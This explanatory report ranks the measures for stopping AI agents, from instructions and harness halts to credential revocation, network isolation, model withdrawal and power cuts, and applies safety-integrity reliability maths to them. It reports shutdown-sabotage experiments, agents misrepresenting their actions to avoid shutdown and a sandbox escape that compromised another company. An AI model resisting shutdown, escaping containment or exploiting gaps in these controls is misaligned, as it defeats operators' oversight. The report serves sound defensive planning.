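# Ranking shutdown, isolation and containment measures for AI systems by reliability

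## What it means to rank ways of stopping an AI system

People can try to stop a misbehaving AI system by telling the model to stop, ending the program that runs it, cancelling the passwords it uses, disconnecting its network or cutting the power to the building. Each of these is a stop measure, meaning any action that halts an AI system, cuts it off or confines it. Ranking the measures means deciding which to try first, which to try if that fails, and which to hold back until everything else has failed or would take too long. Whoever ranks them has to estimate how likely each one is to work and how much damage it does, and check that whatever defeats the first measure will not also defeat the next.

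Chemical plants have a settled order of protections, which Perez (2026) describes in *The Law of Stop*. An operator answers an alarm, an automatic system shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical barriers deal with what gets past both. AI has no such order. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

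### What runs when an AI agent acts

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the computation that turns input text into output text. It becomes an agent, able to carry out a task over many steps, when somebody wraps it in a second program, called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), likewise describes Claude Code, the company's programming agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

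Suppose a company has an agent that answers customers' email. The harness picks up a new message, adds its standing instructions and any notes from earlier steps, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns text that includes a request to send a reply, but no reply is sent until the harness acts on the request. The harness checks the request against any limits the company has set, then sends the reply through a mail account whose credentials (the password or digital key) it holds. It feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle starts again.

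The model usually runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which the developer may own or rent, while the harness may run on a laptop or on a server in another country. A network connects the harness to the model and to the outside services it uses. Operators start, stop and configure the machines through management software called the control plane, and all of this needs electricity. An agent therefore depends on weights, a harness, credentials, a network, chips and power, which several companies may control.

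Perez concludes from this arrangement that a model may produce text that refuses or evades a shutdown, but the text has an effect only if the harness executes it. The harness is conventional software, so an operator can revoke its credential, close its account or cut its connection whatever the model produces.

Cutting off the model alone may not stop an AI system. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that if one developer withdraws its model, the harness (the software that runs the model) can switch to another developer's. He added that a harness may need only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit on many computers at once, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. His reasons don't fully support that conclusion, because a copy of the harness does nothing without a machine to run on and a model to call, and calling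 a commercial model requires a working account. Nguyen's point holds best where the harness already has accounts with several providers or can use a model whose weights anyone may download.

### Several actions under one name

News reports and bills use the term "kill switch" for nearly all of this. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that in a single building the switch could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or blocking internet access. At global scale, according to the same article, it might mean turning off the internet. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software firm MuleSoft has a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. Axios also applied the term to a 2024 proposal for chips that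 will not run without valid authorisation. These actions differ in who can take them, how fast they work and what else they stop.

Perez objects to the term because it makes stopping look purely mechanical and binary, as though a single act were enough to stop a machine. An agent that has halted may leave behind tasks it had scheduled and instructions it had sent, and somebody has to close these one by one.

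The actions differ in what they change. Shutdown ends the computation that runs the system. Isolation cuts the system's connections (network, tools, credentials) and may leave it running. Containment keeps a system, or an incident already under way, within a boundary so that its effects do not spread. If the company with the email agent ends the harness and the model's computation, it has shut the agent down. If it cancels the mail password, it has isolated the agent from its mailbox, though the agent may keep composing replies it cannot send. Running the agent from the start on a machine that could reach only a test mailbox would have been containment.

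Shutdown, isolation and containment overlap in practice, and authors draw the lines between them differently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses "containment" for every step that stops an incident, including power cuts, and accepts that a contained system may survive. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) separates stopping one of an agent's actions from stopping its whole run. It also notes that an agent may have handed work to other agents, so overseers who want to stop the run need a record of every sub-process it started. They also need a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake.

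The primary measure is the one to try first. The secondary measure is the one to try if the primary fails, and the last-resort measure is for when all others have failed or cannot work in time. These labels describe the order in which to use the measures, not how strong they are. Cancelling a password may be the right primary measure for the email agent but useless against a copy on someone else's hardware.

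### The quantities behind a ranking

Safety engineers have names for the things a ranking must weigh.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | An occasion on which someone needs a stop measure | A pan catches fire |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that the measure does not work on such an occasion | One kitchen extinguisher in fifty jams when somebody squeezes the handle |
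| Spurious activation | A stop that takes effect when nobody needed one | A treadmill halts in mid-run because its safety clip slipped off |
| Collateral harm | Damage that the measure itself does to users, services and bystanders | Sprinklers put out a wastepaper fire and soak every computer in the office |
| Safe state | The condition in which a stopped system does no further harm and its absence does none either | A broken-down car stands on the hard shoulder and not in the fast lane |
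| Common-cause failure | One event or shared weakness disables several measures at once | A blown fuse puts out both bedside lamps |

The probability of failure on demand depends on the people who must use a device as well as on the device itself. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, so the button failed as a stop measure during that time. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

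Efforts to prevent people from triggering a stop mechanism needlessly can make it more likely to go unused in an emergency. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. AI agents have already shown the opposite weakness, stopping when they should not. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

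A safe state is harder to define for an AI system than for an escalator. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists and officials, gives the example of a system that drives a car, whose off switch has to pass the driving to something else. Common-cause failure can also invalidate the calculations behind a whole ranking. Two measures that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. If both work through the same control plane, one outage there defeats both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about safeguards that look separate but share communications, infrastructure or sources of information.

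### Why the most reliable measure is often not the first to try

An instruction to stop works only if the AI system complies. Perez reports an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over anything the user types. These tests were artificial, but in a separate benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, which is still too often to rely on an instruction alone.

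Cutting the power does not depend on any software complying, but it also stops everything else on the circuit. Vermeer pointed out that a company that shuts off a data centre to halt one agent halts all the other work in the building. Gruetzemacher lists the infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs, roughly in order of the damage that shutting each part off might do, starting with data centres and networks and ending with power generation and distribution. He expects that shutting off power generation and distribution would harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. These are his judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that the damage increases along the list.

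Measures that depend least on the AI system's cooperation tend to be the bluntest. One valuable exception is revoking a credential, which needs no consent from the model and can affect a single agent. It belongs near the top of many lists, provided the agent has no second credential. In general, a narrow measure should come first when it usually works and a failed attempt takes little time. If harm is growing quickly, or a failed attempt would give the system time to copy itself elsewhere, an operator may do better to start with a blunt one.

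### One agent, a fleet, or a system at large

The ranking also depends on the setting. In the easiest case, one organisation runs one agent, knows which machines it uses and holds its credentials. Sienicki and Sienicki, who doubt that off switches are enough in general, accept that disconnecting a model on known infrastructure is often practical and effective. Gruetzemacher puts every response up to closing a single facility in the mildest of his three classes.

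When a developer shuts down its whole fleet, the main worry is collateral harm. The developer may be running many copies of one model for customers who have built their own services on it, and it has the technical means to stop them all. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from every user because it could not separate out the foreign nationals whom a government order covered.

The hardest case is a system with copies on machines that its operator does not control. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in matters most here, because the original may be shut down while the activity continues. Gruetzemacher warns that closing data centres or networks will work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and a capable system may have moved to consumer devices. He also doubts that many incidents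 would call for closing just two or three data centres. The step up from closing one facility is likely to be very large, which leaves planners few measures of intermediate severity.

### Whether a "kill switch" is a meaningful idea

The question became practical in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress soon proposed kill-switch bills. The Indian Express (2026) reported that on September 18 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up an expert panel to study a kill switch, among other things, nearly two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one. Hale (2026) writes in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month.

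Supporters regard the ability to shut a system down as a minimum. Congressman Ted Lieu called it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch, in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his office. Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, argued more modestly in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the requirement would not make AI secure but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet. Newsom's order also calls for continuing independent verification that the mechanism works, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

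Critics answer that there is no single thing to switch off. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. The Indian Express listed other objections: data centres have backup systems, an abrupt stop could disrupt services that depend on AI, and attackers might seize the switch. The newspaper said most experts consider kill switches impractical, but it cited no survey.

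In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual arguments for existential risk from AI systems that humans cannot easily shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that some of the technical remedies greatly reduce model performance. His argument counts against sacrificing a lot of performance to build compliance into the model, but much less against external measures such as a tested way to revoke credentials.

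Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics arises because they have different situations in mind. Wilson's objection applies strongly to a system that has already spread, but only weakly to a requirement that a developer be able to stop the copies on its own chips. Supporters claim too much when they suggest that this ability would also stop copies running elsewhere.

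## Listing the points at which an AI system can be stopped

A company that runs an agent on machines it controls can intervene at many points, from the model's text output to the electricity supply. Perez wants the law to require a working stop at each of them, and his data suggest that many are missing today. He had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and he kept 1,213. Nobody stopped the system in roughly eighty percent of those. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly the technical means for agentic systems, and a legal or institutional power for informational or economic harm. These proportions are rough because language models did the coding.

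Stop measures are best sorted by what enforces them. An instruction works only if the model complies. Software around the model, such as the harness or a firewall, can enforce a stop whatever text the model returns, provided the software works and the agent can't alter it. An unplugged cable or an open circuit breaker needs no software. The same measure can belong to either of the last two groups. For example, disconnecting a group of machines relies on software if an engineer sends a command to a network switch, but not if the engineer pulls out the cable.

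Suppose the company with the email agent has a second agent that pays suppliers. It reads invoices, compares them with orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. Its harness runs on a rented cloud server and calls a model that another firm hosts. The agent can also start helper agents to chase missing paperwork.

### Telling the model to stop

The narrowest measure is a message to the agent. Somebody types "stop paying invoices", the harness adds this to the text it sends to the model, and the model has to respond by ending the run instead of requesting another payment. The message has no effect until the harness next calls the model, so if the agent is in the middle of a ten-minute database search, the message may take ten minutes to reach the model. Anyone who can write to the agent can use this measure, and another message reverses it.

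A message also lets a cooperative agent finish its current ledger entry, cancel its scheduled reminders and list what it has started. The operator should still check that list against the harness's logs and the bank's records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored by American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions and may misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown.

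Standing instructions can also fail because the model loses them during a long task. On August 20, 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency asked organisations to consider whether a long task might outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The harness then has to compress older text, and a rule such as "ask before paying more than £10,000" may drop out. The NCSC suggested repeating critical instructions, but its broader advice was "do not rely on prompting alone".

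### Halting the agent in its harness

In a typical design, the harness checks for a stop signal on each pass through its loop, before it calls the model or carries out a request. When the operator sends the signal, the harness discards any request it has not yet carried out and the session ends, usually within seconds. If the harness does not respond, an administrator can kill its process through the operating system. To undo the halt, the company restarts the session from whatever record the harness saved.

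All of this assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its harness. An agent that is allowed to edit files on the machine running its harness might be able to change the harness or start a second copy. The NCSC's advice includes a scale for this kind of separation. Turner describes it as running from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware.

The operator also needs to know what the agent has started. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. Halting the parent agent may not halt its sub-agents, and ending a session may not end a program that the agent launched in the background.

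MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, claims that its Agent Kill Switch can do all this for all of a company's agents. The product works through a gateway, a checkpoint for the agents' traffic. MuleSoft says an operator can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts off traffic to the agent instantly. A soft stop suits a payment agent that is halfway through a ledger entry, unless the entry is fraudulent.

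MuleSoft also says that a "Restore" command returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, so a false alarm delays the agent by a few seconds. The command may restore the agent's own memory, but no such command can unsend an email or recall a payment that has cleared. The product was not yet generally available when MuleSoft made these claims, and the announcement cites no independent test.

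MuleSoft explains in a separate post that the switch can single out one agent because every agent already has a verified identity. The post also cites a survey of 306 chief information security officers, fewer than half of whom could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. Unregistered agents are likely to be the hardest to stop this way.

### Revoking credentials and closing connections

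Revoking a credential cuts off the agent's access to a service but leaves the agent running. The operator finds and disables the agent's account at the bank, cancels any open sessions and replaces any key the agent shared with other programs. The bank's system then rejects the agent's next payment instruction. Whoever issues the credential can revoke it, which may be the company, its cloud provider or the bank, and can restore access by issuing a new one.

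Revocation can take effect late. Many services accept a token, a temporary digital pass, by checking its signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether it is still valid, so a cancelled token works until it expires. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a related weakness, in which a system checks permissions once at start-up and keeps using the result even after those permissions are withdrawn. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. If tokens last fifteen minutes, a revoked agent keeps its access for fifteen minutes at most, provided that nobody renews them and the service ends open sessions when their tokens expire.

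Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended time-bound credentials in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry also works without anyone detecting a problem, because the agent loses its access unless a person or program renews it.

The NCSC likewise recommended giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and each agent a separate identity. It counts as credentials not only keys but also authenticated sessions and OAuth grants, which let a program use somebody's account without the password. It also suggested that a proxy, an intermediary program, could add the credential to each request so that the agent never possesses it. The operator can then cut off the agent at the proxy without having to find copies of a key.

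An operator can also disable the agent's tools and cut its network connections. The operator disables a tool by removing it from the harness's list or shutting down the service behind it. An administrator cuts network access by changing a rule at a firewall or proxy that all the agent's traffic has to cross. New connections fail within seconds or minutes, though some firewalls let open connections continue until somebody resets them. The agent can keep working with whatever is on its own machine, and reversing the rule change reconnects it.

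Removing only the tools that let an agent change things does not fully contain it. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that an agent with read-only access can still leak private data by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. Requesting a page can also trigger actions on the site, such as a confirmation or a password reset. An operator who wants to isolate a read-only agent therefore has to restrict where it can connect.

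### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

The NCSC wrote its advice after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that in July 2026 a government-backed assessment found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project but failed.

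The agency told organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. According to Turner, it added that this may take more than stopping the AI process. Operators may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also advised organisations to separate agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services where possible, which makes that interruption easier. Inference is the computation that turns a model's input into output. If the payment agent's harness and its model run in different places, the company can cut the connection between them. The harness then sends its next batch of text, receives no answer, retries and eventually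 stops. The agent cannot choose a next step without a model, but a command already under way may still finish, and the agent's credentials remain valid.

Whether it stays stopped depends on what else the harness can reach. Heaton sets out the NCSC's four levels of network restriction:

- Level 1 gives the agent unrestricted internet access.
- Level 2 limits it to an approved list of destinations.
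- Level 3 lets it reach only the service that runs its model.
- Level 4 allows no external connection and puts the model inside the sandbox with the agent.

At level 1, a harness that loses one model can call another if it has an account with that provider. At level 3, the link to the model is the harness's only outside connection, so cutting it removes both the model and any way out of the sandbox. Level 4 contains the agent most tightly, and Turner reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust approach for particularly high-risk work. But level 4 has no outside link to the model to cut, so if the agent misbehaves inside the sandbox, the operator has to stop the process, the job or the machine.

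The payment agent could not work at levels 3 or 4 as they stand, because it has to reach the bank. Level 2 would suit it, with the bank and a single model provider on the list. Leaving a second provider off the list makes the agent easier to stop, but an outage at the first provider then halts it.

The NCSC also warned that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in these controls, so it advised using several layers of isolation and regularly checking their configuration. This interim advice, which formal guidance will replace, describes capabilities that an organisation should have but does not rank them.

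### Stopping jobs and withdrawing models

The control plane is the level above the single agent. It runs jobs, each a program or group of programs, on one or more machines, and an administrator can order a job to stop. Each machine then signals its part of the job to exit, waits for a short grace period and kills whatever is still running. The default grace period is thirty seconds in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing such jobs.

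Killing the program directly may achieve nothing, because control planes normally restart programs that fail. The administrator has to change the instruction the control plane is following, for example by setting the required number of copies to zero. This requires a working control plane, administrative rights and an accurate record of which jobs belong to the agent. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised IT Brew's readers to make an inventory of their agents and divide them into smaller groups manageable through existing cloud controls. An administrator can then stop one group without having to guess about the rest.

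A cloud customer can stop its own jobs, and the cloud provider can stop any customer's. Stopping the job that runs the payment agent's harness affects one company, while stopping the model's job at the firm that hosts it could affect every customer using those machines. Administrators can restart the jobs but lose any unsaved data.

A provider can go further and withdraw a model by removing it from the list of models that customers may call, so that its servers reject new requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a known way around the models' safeguards. It then restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the withdrawal.

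A provider can withdraw only the copies it controls. Partners that host the model on their own machines have to act too, and nobody can withdraw weights that users have already downloaded. Withdrawal also doesn't stop the customers' harnesses. MuleSoft advertises a feature that lets a company redirect all its agents from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's by changing one reference, after which "every agent using it flips instantly". If the claim is accurate, a customer with accounts at both firms could have its agents working again almost as soon as one firm withdrew a model. The feature is meant to protect customers from depending on a single supplier, but it also makes withdrawal by one supplier a less reliable way to stop their agents.

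### Disconnecting a cluster or cutting its power

A cluster is a group of machines joined by a fast internal network so that they can work as one. To disconnect a cluster, data centre staff identify every link to the outside and unplug it or switch it off. Outside users lose contact immediately, but the machines still have power and can communicate with each other, so a model and a harness in the same cluster can continue any task that needs nothing from elsewhere. The operators may be unable to monitor the machines unless they keep a separate management link, which an agent might exploit.

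Disconnecting the cluster's network cables takes minutes if staff are on site with an accurate map of the cabling, and longer if someone has to travel or trace an undocumented link. Reconnecting the cables reverses the isolation, but programs on the cluster may then send whatever they queued while it was offline.

Cutting the power ends the computation. In a data centre, batteries take over when the outside supply fails, and generators start soon afterwards. Staff therefore have to open the circuit breakers between the batteries and the machines, or use an emergency power-off control that does so. They also need to prevent anyone from switching the power back on before the investigation is complete. If they open the breakers through remote management software, the shutdown also depends on that software.

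The machines stop within moments of losing power, but the weights, the harness and any scheduled tasks remain on disk. When power returns, a machine that starts its programs automatically may resume the work. Staff therefore need to disable the relevant jobs or remove the disks before restoring power.

Both measures affect only the machines in one place. No ordinary operator could carry out the broader versions, such as shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

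### Chips that need permission to run

Most of the measures so far require somebody to act when trouble starts, but a credential with an expiry date lapses by itself. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar arrangement for AI chips. Under its "operating license" scheme, as Axios describes it, a chip would not run without valid authorisation.

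An issuer could give a particular chip a digitally signed licence that lapses after a set running time or amount of computation. The chip checks the signature before it starts and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts or slows down until it receives a new licence. To stop the chip, the issuer only has to withhold the renewal.

The length of a chip licence determines how useful it is in an emergency. A thirty-day licence could leave a dangerous system running for a month, while a one-hour licence would halt legitimate work whenever the issuer's service failed for more than an hour. A licence also covers every program on the chip, so withholding it to stop one agent would stop everything else that depends on the chip.

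The scheme is still a proposal. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge AI chips contained the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would keep running. Axios names no manufacturer that sells AI chips with a mandatory licence of this kind, so an operator ranking measures in 2026 cannot rely on having such chips.

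Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, launched Sentry on September 28, 2026. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries, but reports no test of whether it does so. Quarantining one agent is a form of isolation, and is much narrower than withholding a licence from a chip. A buyer would want to know which part of the stopping mechanism runs on separate hardware, and whether an agent that took over the main machine could switch that part off.

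### The inventory

The table groups the measures by what enforces them and lists each group roughly from narrow to broad. The speeds are engineering estimates, counted from when someone gives the order. Deciding to give the order can take longer than carrying it out. For example, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts gives responders 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false before they must pause the activity.

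| Measure | What enforces it | What it acts on | What it needs | Usual holder | Speed once ordered | How to undo it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop | The model's compliance | The model's next output | A compliant model and a working harness | Anyone who can message the agent | Seconds to minutes | Send another message | Everything, if the model does not comply |
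| Halt in the harness | Software | A session or an agent | A harness the agent cannot alter; a list of sub-agents | Company running the agent | Seconds | Restart from the saved record | Sub-agents, background programs |
| Revoking credentials | Software | Access to particular services | A separate identity for each agent; services that recheck access | Issuer of the account or key | Seconds, or until the token expires | Issue new credentials | The agent itself; any access through a second credential |
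| Closing tools and network | Software | The agent's outside connections | A checkpoint that all traffic crosses | Company's network administrators | Seconds to minutes | Restore the tool or rule | Local work; connections already open |
| Cutting the link to the model | Software | The agent's ability to choose a next step | A model that runs separately; no alternative model | Company running the agent, or model provider | Seconds to minutes | Restore the link | Commands already under way |
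| Stopping jobs | Software | Chosen programs on many machines | A working control plane; accurate job records | Cloud customer or provider | Seconds to minutes | Start the jobs again | Jobs in other accounts or with other providers |
| Withdrawing a model | Software | Every user's access to that model | Control of every hosted copy | Developer or hosting company | Minutes to hours | Make the model available again | Downloaded copies; harnesses that switch models |
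| Disconnecting a cluster | Unplugged cables | All traffic in and out | Staff on site; a map of every link | Data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Reconnect the cables | Everything inside the cluster |
| Cutting power | Open circuit breakers | Every machine on the circuit | Access to breakers beyond the batteries | Data-centre operator | Seconds at the breaker; longer if staff must travel | Restore power and restart, often over hours | Copies elsewhere |
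| Withholding a chip licence (proposed) | The chip | Every program on the chip | Chips with a tamper-resistant licence check | Licence issuer | Up to the rest of the licence period | Issue a new licence | Chips without the mechanism |

Different organisations control these measures, and few control more than half. The company with the payment agent can use most of the software measures but can't withdraw the model or enter the data centre. The model's provider can refuse to serve the agent but can't cancel its account at the bank. IT Brew raises the same problem for AI built into other business software, where it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut it down. An operator's own version of the table should therefore list a name and telephone number for the holder of each measure. It should also leave out any measure that nobody in the organisation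 can use or request, and mark those that share an administrator account or a control plane.

### Work that outlives the stop

No measure in the table reverses what the agent has already done. Gulf News describes an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Likewise, preventing further changes to customer records does not correct the earlier ones. The newspaper warns that people could take a quiet dashboard to mean the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

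Suppose the company discovers at 2 p.m. that its payment agent has been accepting forged invoices. One payment has cleared, another is waiting at the bank for the overnight run, and a third is a draft in the harness. A helper agent on a different server will email more suppliers at 6 p.m.

Halting the harness stops the draft. It stops the helper only if the harness keeps a record of its sub-agents and passes the halt on to them. Revoking the bank credential blocks new payments, but the bank may still execute the one it has already accepted. Cutting power to the harness's server also stops the draft, but not the helper or the overnight run. To stop the waiting payment, somebody has to contact the bank before its cut-off time. Recovering the payment that has cleared may depend on the recipient's bank or a court.

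The same records matter when the company restarts the agent. If staff restart it before cancelling the six o'clock task and checking the unfinished payments, the agent may repeat a payment the bank has already made or resume acting on the forged invoices.

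## Estimating how likely each measure is to work

Revoking the payment agent's bank credential may work every time an engineer tries it. But stopping the agent also depends on somebody noticing the forged invoices, deciding to act on them, and revoking every other credential that the agent and its helpers can use. An estimate of the measure's reliability that leaves out these steps will be too high, often by a wide margin.

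### The chain from danger to stop

A successful stop has four links. A person or a monitoring program notices the danger, somebody decides to stop the agent, the command takes effect, and it reaches every running copy. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links held:

P(stop) = P(noticed) × P(decision, if noticed) × P(command works, if given) × P(every copy reached, if the command works)

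Suppose the company notices 60% of dangerous episodes, its staff order a stop in 80% of those, the bank honours 99.9% of revocations, and a revocation covers every copy of the agent 95% of the time. Multiplying 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.999 × 0.95 gives 0.456, so the company stops the agent in fewer than half of the episodes, even though the bank fails to honour only one revocation in a thousand. Reducing those failures to one in 100,000 leaves the result at 46%, while noticing 90% of episodes raises it to 68%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so the least reliable step is usually the one to improve first.

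These figures are invented, but a company can estimate its own. To measure detection, it can plant forged invoices and count how many its monitoring catches. If it catches 14 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The company can run unannounced exercises to measure how often staff order a stop and how quickly they do it. To check the last link, it can compare its list of agents with those that are running.

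Staff who act on nearly every clear alarm may ignore most vague ones, so the company has to estimate the second link in the formula for the alarms its monitoring actually produces. It also needs a separate estimate for each kind of danger, because monitoring that catches forged invoices may miss an agent that leaks suppliers' bank details.

A stop can also come too late. Suppose the bank will release a fraudulent payment in an hour. If staff take 20 minutes to notice the fraud and 30 to decide, and the agent's token takes another 15 to expire, the stop takes effect five minutes after the money has gone. The company should set the deadline first and then estimate the chance of meeting it.

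Revoking a credential, cutting the network and cutting the power usually depend on the same alarm and the same people, so a missed alarm defeats all three. A credential that expires every evening depends only on the last two links, which hold 95% of the time with the figures above. But the agent can do harm until evening, and if a program renews the credential automatically unless somebody objects, stopping the agent again depends on someone noticing the problem and deciding to act.

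### Safety integrity levels

Process plants grade their protective systems by reliability, using IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand separates the standard's requirements into what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. The standard expresses that likelihood as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

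For a function needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a band of average probability of failure on demand. Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker, publishes these bands in its guide to the standard. The last column below, calculated separately as explained later, shows how many tests in a row a measure must pass to show with 95% confidence that its probability of failure is below the band's upper limit.

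| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Upper limit in words | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 failure in 100 demands | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 29,956 |

In the invented example, the bank's revocation service fails once in a thousand uses, just inside the SIL 2 band, but the whole chain fails 54% of the time, far too often even for SIL 1. Plant engineers grade the complete function, from the sensor that detects high pressure to the valve that closes, and an AI operator should do the same.

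The bands apply only to functions that people need at most once a year. A company with hundreds of agents may need to halt one every week, and for functions used that often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. A level also requires quality control, verification and minimum redundancy, so a developer cannot call its kill switch "SIL 3" based only on the number of tests it has passed.

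### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A stop measure can break long before anyone needs it. A valve rusts open, or an emergency script relies on a bank interface that the bank has since replaced. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. For a single device, they estimate the average probability of failure on demand as roughly

λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device is broken is close to zero. It then grows almost in a straight line and reaches about λ × T just before the next test, so the average over the interval is half of that. A workshop by the 61508 Association, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), uses the standard's own simplified formulas to calculate this average for a typical safety function.

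Suppose the company's revocation script breaks unnoticed once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 a year. With one test a year, the probability of failure on demand is about 0.1. Monthly tests lower it to 0.008 and weekly tests to 0.002. Weekly testing therefore moves the script from the edge of SIL 1 well into the SIL 2 band without any change to the script itself.

The formula assumes that λ × T is small, that every test finds every fault, that somebody repairs each fault at once, and that failures arrive at a steady rate. The last assumption fits corrosion better than software faults, which tend to appear when somebody changes something. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and recommends continuous testing by an organisation's own AI agents.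 A company should therefore test its stop measures on a fixed schedule and after every change to accounts, networks or harnesses.

A test must confirm that the measure has its intended effect. A script can print "credential revoked" while the credential still works, so testers should revoke a duplicate agent's credential, have that agent attempt a small payment, and confirm that the bank rejects it.

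### How many successful tests are enough

If a measure works with probability R each time, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of R with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough successes that a measure no better than R would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. That requires Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

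For R = 0.999 the answer is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740 tests.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies this figure to flight termination systems, which end the flight of a rocket that strays off course. It requires an analysis showing that each system has a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95% confidence level. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, carried the same figure for the command control system in a copy it checked in February 2026. The required analysis must use an approved method and a statistically valid model of the system, so engineers can draw on evidence about components instead of running 2,995 tests.

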